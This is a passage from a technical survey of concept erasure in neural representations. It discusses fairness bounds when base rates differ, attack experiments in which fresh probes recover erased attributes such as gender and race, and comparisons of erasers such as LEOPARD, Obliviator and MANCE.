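If R predicts Y perfectly, Q₀ and Q₁ do not overlap, so the remaining distance equals the base-rate gap. The bound for approximate independence then falls to zero, which allows a perfect classifier.

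Independence given Y still allows R to leak A through Y. In the income example, an adversary who already knows a person's income learns nothing more about gender from R, but one who doesn't can infer the income from R and use it to guess gender with up to 60% accuracy. When Y = A, the condition allows R to reveal A completely. This condition may therefore suit a lender who considers differences in true repayment rates legitimate, but it does not suit a hospital that needs to keep A secret.

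To approximate the condition, Zhao and colleagues train one adversary on people with Y = 1 and another on people with Y = 0, and weight the task loss so that positive and negative labels count equally. On a dataset of criminal defendants with nearly balanced labels, this method lost the least accuracy of the fair methods they compared. On the Adult dataset, where only about a quarter of the labels are positive, it nearly eliminated the difference between men's and women's error rates, which stayed at about 12 points for the other methods. But the equal weighting increased the total error considerably.

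Such a representation is also specific to one task. Lechner and colleagues consider two labels for the same population that are neither identical nor exact opposites, where the base rate of at least one differs between groups. They prove that no representation can allow perfect prediction of both labels while guaranteeing equalised odds for every classifier on both tasks. If R determines both labels, each label can serve as a classifier for the other task, and satisfying equalised odds in both directions would force the base rates to be equal across groups.

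Independence given Y has an advantage over full independence when populations change. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) considers a change in base rates alone, such as a disease becoming more common among women while its symptoms stay the same. Q₀ and Q₁ do not change, so conditional independence still holds. Full independence generally fails because the mixture in each group changes. In one experiment, the researchers trained on data with equal base rates and tested on data that lacked 75% of one group's positive examples. The gap in positive predictions for the fully independent representation rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while the gap in error rates for the conditional one fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

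Requiring conditional independence can also reduce accuracy. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) measures usefulness by I(Ŷ; Y) and the violation of independence by I(Ŷ; A | Y), the information the prediction gives about A once Y is known. Suppose X and A are independent given Y, and every combination of Y and A can occur. Xu proves that a predictor with zero violation is then no more useful than the best predictor that uses X alone, even if it has access to A. Under these assumptions, an eraser that takes only X as input loses no usefulness, because X is already independent of A given Y. Real data often do not satisfy the assumptions. On a bank dataset, Xu found that reducing the violation sacrificed little usefulness at first but a great deal close to zero.

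### Requiring both kinds of independence

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if R is independent of A both overall and among people with the same label, and the base rates differ between the groups, then R cannot help predict Y. This follows from the equation for the mixtures: if P₁ = P₀ but π₁ ≠ π₀, then Q₁ must equal Q₀, so R has the same distribution for positive and negative labels. When base rates differ, a fully erased representation that still predicts Y must therefore have different distributions in the two groups among people who share a label.

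Their theorem also covers approximate independence. For a binary classifier, let ε be the gap between the groups in positive predictions, and ρ the larger of their gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. In each group,

|true positive rate − false positive rate| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |π₀ − π₁|

The left side is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one. With base rates of 30% and 10%, it can be at most 0.5 when ε = ρ = 0.05. When ε = 0, a classifier that reaches 0.8 in either group must have a gap of at least 16 percentage points between the groups in one of the two rates.

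If both groups have exactly the same true and false positive rates, Matsui Smola and Smola obtain a stronger bound on the overall error:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y) ≥ min(p, 1 − p) · (1 − ε / |π₀ − π₁|), where p = P(Y = 1)

In the income example with equally common groups, p is 0.2, and ε = 0.05 gives a minimum error of 15%. Zhao and Gordon's bound gives only 7.5%, while always predicting a low income has an error of 20%.

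The researchers compared several existing methods with these limits on two income datasets and one of criminal defendants. Most of the learned representations retained much less information about Y than the theorem allows. A method that chooses a separate, randomised threshold for each group came close to the limit, up to the point where more accuracy required unequal error rates. This method needs the group label for every decision, but the comparison suggests that much of the learned representations' loss comes from how they were trained and is avoidable.

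Parikh and colleagues measured the effects of both kinds of independence on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To widen the base-rate gaps, they removed half the positive examples from one group. The table gives three of their results. Both AUC columns use the measure introduced earlier, for which 0.5 is chance level.

| Data and target | Task AUC | Best probe's AUC for A | Gap in error rates |
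|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, no erasure | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Adult, full independence | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Adult, independence given Y | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census, no erasure | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census, full independence | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census, independence given Y | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| X-rays (fluid in lungs), no erasure | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| X-rays, full independence | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
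| X-rays, independence given Y | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

On the two tabular datasets, aiming for full independence greatly reduced accuracy and widened the gap in error rates. On the X-rays it did neither, although the probe's AUC of 0.62 shows that the erasure was incomplete. Parikh and colleagues conclude that developers who want fairness should generally avoid full independence when base rates differ, and should remove only the demographic information that is not needed for accurate prediction. This advice does not apply to privacy, where the leakage itself is the harm.

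## Attack experiments: whether protection carries over to a new adversary

An attack experiment tests an eraser against an adversary that its designer did not train it against. The experimenter fits the eraser against one adversary, freezes it, and applies it to every representation. The experimenter then trains a different probe from scratch on the erased vectors and their labels. If this probe beats chance on fresh examples, the eraser has not fully removed the concept. If the probe fails, another might still succeed, so the experiment cannot confirm erasure.

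### A built-in adversary that fails and a fresh probe that succeeds

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran an early version of this experiment on Twitter messages. They trained an encoder, a network that turns a tweet into a vector, to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The concept to erase was the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels came from an earlier model that used the writer's location and words, so they mostly track dialect. Each concept had two equally common values, so chance accuracy was 50%.

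To remove the concept, they trained the encoder together with an adversary, a network with one hidden layer of 300 units. With gradient reversal, the adversary receives the encoder's vector unchanged, but the gradient that flows back to the encoder is multiplied by a negative number. Each training step therefore improves the adversary's weights and changes the encoder to make the adversary worse.

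The adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the same architecture on the same data.

| Task | Concept | Probe's accuracy without adversarial training | Fresh probe's accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
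| Mentions | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the built-in adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, while the fresh probe reached 56.0% on the same tweets.

A simple example shows how this gap, which Elazar and Goldberg called surprising, can arise. Suppose R is a single number that equals either A or 1 − A, and the encoder switches from one code to the other whenever the adversary has learned the current one. The adversary never does well for long, yet R determines A at every moment. Once the encoder is frozen, the code stops changing, so a newly trained probe soon gets every answer right. A real encoder may do something subtler, but the built-in adversary's score still measures only how well one set of adversary weights predicts A, and the encoder has just been trained to defeat those weights.

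Another possible explanation is that the encoder had learned to remove race from its representations of the training tweets but not of new ones. To check this, Elazar and Goldberg trained new probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. In the sentiment task, the probe recovered race 62.2% of the time, so the encoder had not fully removed race from the training tweets' representations either. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, the figure was 59.7%.

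Stronger built-in adversaries gave mixed results. In the sentiment task, enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to between 500 and 8,000 did not protect race any better. Using five adversaries at once reduced the fresh probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the task. When the researchers made race correlate with sentiment in the training data, larger adversaries raised the fresh probe's accuracy from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

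### Does the attack carry over to new people?

A successful attack may also depend on the particular people in the dataset. The gender and age data contained up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 users, so a test on 10,000 tweets covers at most 436 people. A probe may learn patterns that happen to separate the men from the women in this group but are of little use for other people.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They tested the fresh probe on tweets from the same collection, written by people who were not in the training data. It recovered gender 53.7% of the time and age 53.5%, both significantly above chance. They then applied the probe to other Twitter samples, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, where its accuracy was mostly indistinguishable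 from 50%. The main exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%.

Even without adversarial training, the accuracy of a probe that predicted age fell from 67.9% on the original collection to about 51% or less in every other domain. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the original gender and age leaks were specific to one sample and would not bias decisions about new people.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which shows that one learned rule did not carry over. A probe trained on labelled blogs or reviews might find a different rule that works there, so the encoder may still reveal the gender of new authors. The retest also does not change the race results. An auditor should test on new people as well as new texts, and train a separate probe for each population in which the erased data will circulate.

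### Is there one kernel that holds the whole concept?

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues looked for an eraser that would protect against every nonlinear adversary. They hypothesised that some kernel has a feature space containing all the information about gender. If so, erasing gender in that space would defeat any predictor.

Their eraser extends the earlier game between a linear predictor and a projection to kernel features φ(x):

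min over θ, max over P of Σₙ L(θ · Pφ(xₙ), aₙ)

Here θ holds the weights of a linear predictor, L is its loss, and P is a projection that removes one direction from the feature space. Both players use the features only through inner products, so they can play the game using just the kernel values, even if φ(x) is infinitely long. Computing the objective exactly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples. This is impractical beyond a few hundred examples, so the researchers use the approximation with 1,024 numbers mentioned earlier. They also let P be any weighted average of projections, which makes the game convex for one player and concave for the other.

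The data were 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words. A word's label came from its position along the line from "she" to "he", so even a linear predictor was more than 99% accurate before erasure.

The researchers tried 31 kernel settings, covering linear, polynomial, Gaussian, Laplace and sigmoid kernels, an equal mixture of these, and a mixture with weights learned for predicting gender. As a check, they trained a linear classifier on the erased features. It scored 50.6%, which is chance level, so the game had worked inside the kernel space. The attacks used the ordinary vectors that a neural network then produced, as described earlier.

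Each row of the table is a kernel used for erasure. The first results column gives the accuracy of an adversary with the same kernel and settings, averaged over settings. The other columns give the accuracy of adversaries with fixed settings that no eraser had used.

| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel | New polynomial | New Gaussian | New Laplace | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
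| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 55% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 61% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 54% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 89% | 65% | 97% |
| Learned mixture | 69% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 57% | 97% |
| Equal mixture | 49% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 58% | 97% |

Protection did not carry over to the new adversaries for any of these kernels. After every erasure, a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units recovered gender 97% of the time, and a polynomial adversary with new settings did so 98% of the time. If protection had carried over for a kernel, its row would be close to 50%. Mixing kernels did not help. The row for the linear kernel is almost the same as the others, so erasing in a nonlinear feature space was no better against these adversaries than ordinary linear erasure.

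Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact, noted earlier, that each kernel and each setting of a kernel uses its own features.

This is probably only part of the explanation for the polynomial kernels. With t = x · y, a cubic kernel expands to

(γt + α)³ = γ³t³ + 3γ²αt² + 3γα²t + α³

For any positive γ and α, a cubic kernel's features include every product of up to three coordinates. Two such kernels therefore differ only in how heavily they weight the same features, so exact protection against one would protect against the other. But the erasure was not exact, because it used 1,024 numbers to approximate the roughly 4.6 million distinct features of a cubic kernel on 300 coordinates.

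The weights also affect how strong the adversary is. One eraser's kernel had γ = 0.05 and α = 1, while the attacking kernel had γ = 0.5 and α = 0.3. The linear terms have about the same weight in both, but in the attacking kernel the quadratic terms weigh 30 times as much and the cubic terms 1,000 times as much. The kernel adversaries were support vector machines, whose training penalizes large coefficients, so they make little use of features with tiny weights. An adversary with γ = 0.05 is therefore close to linear, and we may learn little about the eraser from its failure.

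The results for individual settings support this reading. The 59% average for polynomial kernels combines accuracies of 49% in every setting with γ = 0.05 and 88% to 93% for cubic kernels with γ = 0.15. For Gaussian kernels, the matching adversary's accuracy rose from 49% to 68% to 89% as γ rose from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.2. The new Gaussian adversary, which reached 96%, had γ = 0.3. Accuracy seems to depend more on how nonlinear the adversary is than on whether the eraser shared its kernel. Running the weaker adversaries against the linear eraser would test this directly.

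The new sigmoid adversary scored 49% against every eraser, and the researchers were surprised that it did worse than a linear one. Its kernel was tanh(0.01t), which is almost exactly 0.01t for vectors of length about 1. This is the linear kernel divided by 100, which makes the penalty on coefficients 100 times as heavy. The adversary was in effect a weak linear classifier, so its score is not evidence that the erasers protect against nonlinear predictors.

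A different kind of test gave a more favourable result. It measured how much more closely male names than female names are associated with scientific rather than artistic fields. This statistic fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one. An engineer relying on this test alone would have concluded that erasure had removed half the bias, even though a small network could still recover gender almost perfectly.

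### Matching whole distributions with LEOPARD

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, by Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), describes an eraser called LEOPARD that compares the groups after erasure, which avoids having to convert kernel features back into vectors. The eraser is a projection, R = PX, that keeps r dimensions of the representation and discards the rest. Training adjusts P to reduce the squared MMD between the groups' distributions of R. The kernel is a sum of five Gaussian kernels, with widths from one eighth to twice the typical distance between examples. A projection cannot reshape the data, so it can hide a concept only by dropping the directions that reveal it.

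Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD by erasing gender from GloVe vectors, gender from BERT vectors of the biographies, and dialect from 300-dimensional vectors of tweets. The table gives the accuracy of neural-network probes, averaged over five runs.

| Eraser | Biographies | GloVe | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 100% | 88.0% |
| LEACE alone | 98.6% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| LEOPARD, r = 150 | 82.1% | 70.3% | 82.8% |
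| LEACE, then LEOPARD, r = 150 | 55.9% | 55.9% | 80.4% |
| LEOPARD, r = 50 | 69.0% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, r = 50 | 54.1% | 50.4% | 67.6% |
| Chance level | 53.5% | 50% | 50% |

On the biographies and GloVe, a kind of adversary not used in training performed close to chance after erasure with LEACE and LEOPARD combined. The kernel-space erasers had failed this test on similar GloVe data. On the tweets, the adversary still predicted dialect correctly about two thirds of the time from 50 dimensions and 57% of the time from 15.

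Training makes the MMD small but not zero. With a Gaussian kernel, an MMD of exactly zero would make the means equal, so running LEACE first should then be unnecessary. In the earlier example of two normal groups whose means differ by 1 in a single coordinate, a linear adversary is right 69% of the time. Yet with 150 coordinates and a kernel as wide as the typical distance between examples, the squared MMD is 0.002, so the training objective looks almost fully minimized.

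LEACE solves this problem exactly. For a binary concept, the orthogonal version that Saillenfest and Lemberger use removes one dimension and makes the two class means equal. Applying LEOPARD afterwards keeps them equal, because the mean of PX is P times the mean of X for any projection P.

On the biographies, LEACE alone lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, but adding it to LEOPARD at r = 150 lowered the accuracy by 26 points. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute the larger drop to LEOPARD's difficulty in removing strong linear signals. Once LEACE removes these signals, LEOPARD's training can presumably concentrate on the nonlinear differences. On the tweets, adding LEACE made little difference.

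Protection also depends on how the eraser is tuned. For the combination at r = 150 on the biographies, the probe's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 63.8% when training estimated the MMD from batches of 512 examples instead of 8,192. With one Gaussian kernel instead of five, it was 61.8%.

### How the choice of probe changes the verdict

The LEOPARD probes came from the scikit-learn library and made at most 20 passes through the training data with a learning rate of 0.0001. On GloVe, with batches of 512 words, this is at most about 440 updates. The library's default optimiser changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update, so no weight could move by much more than 0.04. This was enough training to find gender after LEACE, but it may be too little to learn a complicated rule.

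Simai and colleagues use a stronger probe, with five hidden layers of 128 units and up to 200 passes through the data. They train it three times from different starting points and report the highest accuracy. They point out that much earlier work relied on scikit-learn's default network, which has one hidden layer of 100 units, and that a weaker probe makes erasure look more effective than it is.

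In one experiment, the researchers steered a language model away from toxic text by applying a map that matches two groups' means and covariances to its internal states. Fresh probes recovered toxicity from the altered states 71.3% of the time, compared with 86.8% before the change. But the map is invertible, so anyone who knows it can undo it. After the researchers did so, fresh probes reached 84.9%, which shows that the altered states still contained information the first probes had failed to use. Testing only with attacks that ignore how the eraser works may therefore greatly underestimate what an informed adversary could do.

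The result of an attack also depends on which examples are used. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trains separate linear probes within each class of the task, and finds that low leakage over the whole dataset does not generally imply low leakage within the classes. For example, suppose a coordinate is higher for women among surgeons and higher for men among nurses, by equal amounts. Over both professions together, the differences may cancel, so that a linear probe finds nothing, but a probe trained on surgeons alone would detect the difference. If R also reveals profession, a nonlinear probe can combine the two and recover gender for everyone.

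Some evaluations also measure how hard the concept is to learn. Saillenfest and Lemberger report a description length, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the erased vectors, with probes predicting the labels in order to shorten the message. A longer message suggests better erasure. For 100,000 biographies, however, sending the gender labels without any prediction takes 100 kilobits. The reported lengths after strong erasure are about 190 to 240 kilobits, so the probes made the message longer, which happens when they assign high probability to wrong labels. Above 100 kilobits, the measure mostly reflects the probes' overconfidence, and a longer message is poor evidence that less information about gender remains.

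The same eraser can score differently in different evaluations. After erasure with FaRM, a nonlinear eraser, gender could be predicted from the biographies 55.6% of the time in the original evaluation and 58.8% of the time when Saillenfest and Lemberger reimplemented it. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little unless one team has run all of them with the same probes. Newer erasers, such as those in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* and *MANCE*, also need such comparisons.

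### What a chance-level result permits one to say

The best LEOPARD result on the biographies was a probe accuracy of 54.1%, with a chance level of 53.5%. If the roughly 100,000 biographies in the test set are independent, the Hoeffding bound from earlier implies with 99% confidence that the probes' average true accuracy is within about half a percentage point of the measured figure. At that confidence level, these networks, trained in this way on roughly 260,000 biographies, recover gender from similar biographies at most about 54.6% of the time on average.

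The same probes recovered gender 98.6% of the time after LEACE, so they can detect at least the kind of nonlinear leak that LEACE leaves behind. Without this comparison, a chance-level score could mean that the probe is broken. A failed attack with a larger network, more data, a different kernel or knowledge of the eraser would rule out one specific way of recovering gender. Claiming that no adversary can recover it would require an argument about the distribution of R itself.

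## Measured trade-offs: useful information lost as leakage nears chance

A low probe score alone doesn't show that an eraser preserves useful information, because an eraser that maps every input to zero also gets a low score. Researchers therefore use the same erased vectors to measure both a probe's accuracy on A and the accuracy of a classifier trained to predict a useful label Y. An eraser that works in steps gives one pair of accuracies per step, and plotting the pairs produces a trade-off curve. The curve shows how much accuracy on Y is lost for each point by which probe accuracy falls, and whether that loss is larger for the last few points than for the first.

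### Obliviator's substitute for a formula

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti start from the requirement that no pair of kernel functions f and g can detect a dependence after erasure:

minimise over r the maximum over f and g of Cov(f(r(X)), g(A))

For a fixed eraser r, the inner problem has an exact solution, and HSIC summarises it in one number. The outer problem has no closed form. It also doesn't reward keeping useful information, so the researchers subtract a second HSIC, between r(X) and the task label. Improving one term can worsen the other, and the problem is not convex.

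Their eraser, Obliviator, replaces this problem with a sequence of smaller ones. Let R be the current version of the representation, starting with X. A small neural network turns R into a new version R′, and training minimises

HSIC(R′, A) − α HSIC(R′, X) − β HSIC(R′, R) − γ HSIC(R′, Y)

where α, β and γ are fixed weights. If task labels are unavailable, the last term disappears. The terms for X and R are useful even when labels exist. HSIC adds up many separate patterns of dependence, and the optimiser tends to sacrifice the weak ones. A pattern that barely shows in the dependence on Y may show more clearly in the dependence on X.

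The second step solves an eigenvalue problem exactly to find kernel functions of R′ that covary strongly with X, R and Y but have zero covariance with A. The values of the best functions become the next R, and the cycle repeats. On its own, this step would have the weakness of earlier kernel methods. It is meant to make useful information easier for the next network to find.

The repetition matters, because when Akbari and colleagues trained a single network with the same loss, the accuracy of gender probes fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated above chance. Using four hidden layers instead of one did not help.

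### How the cost rises towards the end

The experiments used vectors from the language models BERT, GPT-2, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The concept was gender in the biographies and race in two sets of tweets. The task for each set of tweets was to predict either sentiment or mentions of other users. After each cycle, the researchers ran ten probes and recorded the highest accuracy. Three probes were neural networks with two hidden layers, trained from different starting points, and seven were support vector machines with Gaussian kernels of various widths.

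Using the strongest of several probes made a large difference to the measured leakage. After erasure by the single four-layer network, the neural probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow kernel was about 80% accurate. The researchers then reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural probes, which did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had therefore survived erasure, and the neural probes had failed at first only because it was hard to learn.

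On BERT vectors fine-tuned for the task, the best earlier erasers left the probes 12 points above chance for mentions, 13 for sentiment and 14 for the biographies. On vectors without fine-tuning, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points. Obliviator brought the probes down to roughly chance in every case. The researchers also trained a network with five hidden layers on the erased biographies, and it barely beat chance even on its training data. They note that this test depends on the network's flexibility.

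With fine-tuned BERT vectors and profession labels, Obliviator took 43 seconds to reduce gender-prediction accuracy from 99.4% to 70%. Reducing it from 63% to chance took 5,596 seconds, about 95% of the total running time.

Simai and colleagues measured how much useful information is lost when the autoencoder described earlier erases gender. On the original BERT vectors, probes predict gender about 99% of the time and profession 80.5% of the time. After 200 passes through the training data, accuracy was 60.4% for gender and 76.3% for profession. After 500 passes, it was 54.7% and 72.3%. Profession accuracy therefore fell about 4 points as gender accuracy fell by the first 39 points, and another 4 as gender accuracy fell by the next 6. One would expect this pattern from the convexity of the privacy funnel, although the funnel is defined in bits rather than accuracy.

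### How much of the loss could a better eraser avoid?

Simai and colleagues compared their eraser with Obliviator at similar gender accuracy. Chance accuracy is 53.7%, and the ranges for Obliviator cover versions with and without profession labels.

| Vectors from | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
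| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder kept more information about profession in every row, although it never used profession labels, so much of Obliviator's loss was avoidable. The comparison slightly overstates how well every eraser performs, because the researchers trained each one five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. The Llama row is also weak evidence about full erasure, since gender accuracy there is still 9 points above chance.

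In earlier experiments by Akbari and colleagues, erasing gender from the DeepSeek vectors caused only a mild drop in profession accuracy when Obliviator could use profession labels, much smaller than the drop for BERT. They infer that the trade-off reflects dependencies a particular model has learned, and not necessarily an inherent link between gender and profession. In the rerun by Simai and colleagues, however, profession accuracy on the original DeepSeek vectors was 84.8%, and even the top of Obliviator's range was about 15 points lower.

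The inference still seems right for these data, because the base rates are the same whichever model encodes the biographies. The joint-error bound also leaves room for improvement. With 28 professions, the base-rate gap becomes the total variation distance between men's and women's distributions of professions, and the same proof applies. A fairness measurement by Akbari and colleagues provides an estimate of this distance. Before erasure, a classifier's rate of predicting a given profession differed between the sexes by 0.0204 on average. If this is a plain average over the 28 professions, the total variation distance is 28 × 0.0204 / 2, or about 0.29. If the true professions differ by about as much as the predicted ones, full independence limits the average of men's and women's accuracy to about 86%. None of the original vectors gave accuracy that high, so the bound does not require any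 loss of accuracy here.

The same measurement suggests that the erasure may have been incomplete. The average difference for BERT was still 0.0147 after erasure, but it would be zero if the predictions were independent of gender. This difference makes the total variation distance between men's and women's predicted professions about 0.21, so an adversary who saw only the predictions could guess gender with at least 57% accuracy. Either the measurement was taken before the erasure finished, or the gender probes failed to detect gender information that is present in the profession classifier's output.

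In other data, part of the trade-off clearly comes from the content itself. Simai and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Any representation that preserves these topics must leak at least that much about toxicity.

### Skewed samples

How much useful information is lost also depends on the sample used to fit the eraser. Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly race correlated with sentiment in a set of tweets. In the most skewed sample, 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. They then ran Obliviator without sentiment labels until the probes' accuracy in predicting race fell to 55%.

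| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Sentiment accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The researchers attribute the growing loss to the sample, which gives a biased estimate of the dependence between the vectors and race. The joint-error bound is too weak to explain the loss. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, the most skewed sample has a base-rate gap of 60 points. An adversary with 55% accuracy corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.1, so the average group error must be at least 25%. The bound would therefore allow 75% accuracy, which is more than the classifier achieved before erasure, and it would allow even more if the test tweets were balanced. A more likely explanation is that race and sentiment share features, and an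 eraser without sentiment labels cannot select the ones worth keeping.

### Chance-level probes and a test that still finds dependence

Simai and colleagues also tested their erased vectors with other kinds of probe. On the biographies, a four-layer network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted gender with 55.6%, 54.3% and 56.8% accuracy. On the tweets labelled for mentions, where chance is 50.1%, the same probes predicted race with 52.9%, 56.0% and 57.3% accuracy. Testing the tweets with only the network would have revealed less than 3 percentage points of leakage, although the nearest-neighbour classifier, a much simpler method, found about 7.

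On the sentiment tweets, no probe scored more than one percentage point above the chance level of 63.1%. The researchers then ran an HSIC permutation test for independence on 20 separate subsamples. With a 5% false alarm rate, about one of the 20 tests should reject independence by chance.

| Examples per test | Rejections, mentions | Rejections, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
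| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Before erasure, the test rejected independence every time, even with 1,000 examples. Erasure reduced HSIC at least 67-fold on both datasets, so it removed most of the dependence that HSIC measures. But the remaining dependence became detectable as the sample grew, so an auditor who stopped at 1,000 examples would have missed it. The sentiment result also shows that probes can perform at chance on vectors that are not independent of the concept.

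### Comparing erasers at a fixed amount of damage

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar compare erasers under fixed limits on damage. Each experiment has one or more control concepts that the eraser should preserve. They report the lowest leakage an eraser achieves when accuracy on these controls may fall by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points.

Their own eraser, MANCE, is based on the assumption that the vectors a model produces for natural inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. In each round, it uses a neural probe to find the direction in which a vector's predicted concept changes fastest. It keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby natural vectors vary, and moves the vector along it by at most a tenth of the average distance to these neighbours. It stops after 60 rounds. MANCE+ applies LEACE first, and MANCE++ also removes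 the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most.

Of the 119 settings, 39 combined 13 language models with three concepts: gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the safety of a response. The control for gender was profession. The other 80 settings used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels. An image model called CLIP had turned each photograph into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers erased each label twice, once with the five labels least correlated with it as controls and once with the five most correlated.

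The next table gives each eraser's average leakage, in percentage points, for the 39 text settings. Its coverage, the number of settings in which it stayed within the limit, is in brackets. INLP removes one linear direction after another, and IGBP repeatedly moves vectors towards the decision boundary of a nonlinear probe.

| Eraser | 1-point limit | 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
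| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.7 (39) |
| IGBP | 9.5 (37) | 9.4 (38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 (38) | 0.7 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |

Coverage matters because each average leaves out the settings in which the eraser exceeded the limit, and these are usually the hardest. At the 1-point limit, MANCE++ has no result for six settings. On the photographs with strongly correlated controls, its average leakage rises from 0.5 to 2.6 points when the limit is raised from 1 point to 3, although a looser limit can only make erasure easier. This is because the average then covers 34 attributes instead of 19. Obliviator's average is 0.0 at both limits, but it covers only 2 attributes at the first and 15 at the second.

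Obliviator's results on text are harder to interpret. A second table in *MANCE* lists its leakage as 0.0 but its coverage as only 13 settings at the 1-point limit, which is inconsistent with the figures above. When erasing gender from vectors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Obliviator left 15.4 points of leakage even at the 10-point limit, whereas the original evaluation by Akbari and colleagues reports nearly complete erasure for a version of the same model. The *MANCE* experiments fitted the erasers to only 7,200 examples and used a layer halfway through the model, which may explain the difference.

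For some models, a small change in the limit had a large effect on leakage. When MANCE++ erased gender from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, leakage was 21.5 points at the 1-point limit, 0.8 at the 3-point limit and 0.0 at the 5-point limit. Restricting MANCE++ to natural directions also seems to help. A version that moved vectors in any direction left 6 to 10 points of leakage and stayed within the limits in at most 33 of the 39 text settings.

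All these leakage figures come from one kind of probe, a small neural network with 128 hidden units and at most 200 training steps. Similar networks scored at chance in the Obliviator experiments while a support vector machine was 80% accurate. The researchers also reported the eraser step where the probe came closest to chance on the test data. With dozens of steps to choose from, this favours steps where the probe happened to train badly. Many of the reported leakages are exactly 0.0, which probably means the probe gave every example the majority answer. That could happen because there was nothing left to learn or because training stopped too early. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar describe their results as measurements under a fixed probe, not as guarantees that the concept is unrecoverable.

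### Checking the photographs against the theorem

In CelebA, the labels Male and Wearing_Lipstick have a correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value. By the joint-error bound, an eraser that made the vectors fully independent of Male would greatly reduce accuracy on Wearing_Lipstick. If a run reported chance-level leakage for Male but little loss of accuracy on Wearing_Lipstick, its vectors would still have to contain information about sex that the leakage test did not detect.

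The following calculation is not in *MANCE* but uses its published figures. For two yes-or-no labels with correlation r, the base-rate gap is

|π₁ − π₀| = |r| · σ_Y / σ_A, where σ = √(share × (1 − share))

After LEACE, a probe still predicted lipstick 40.0 points above chance. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the chance level for lipstick is at most 60%. Likewise, a leakage of 37.7 points for Male means its chance level is at most 62.3%. Both labels are therefore fairly balanced, and the gap between women's and men's lipstick rates lies between 0.78 and 0.83. If lipstick predictions were fully independent of Male, the average of men's and women's error rates would be at least 39%.

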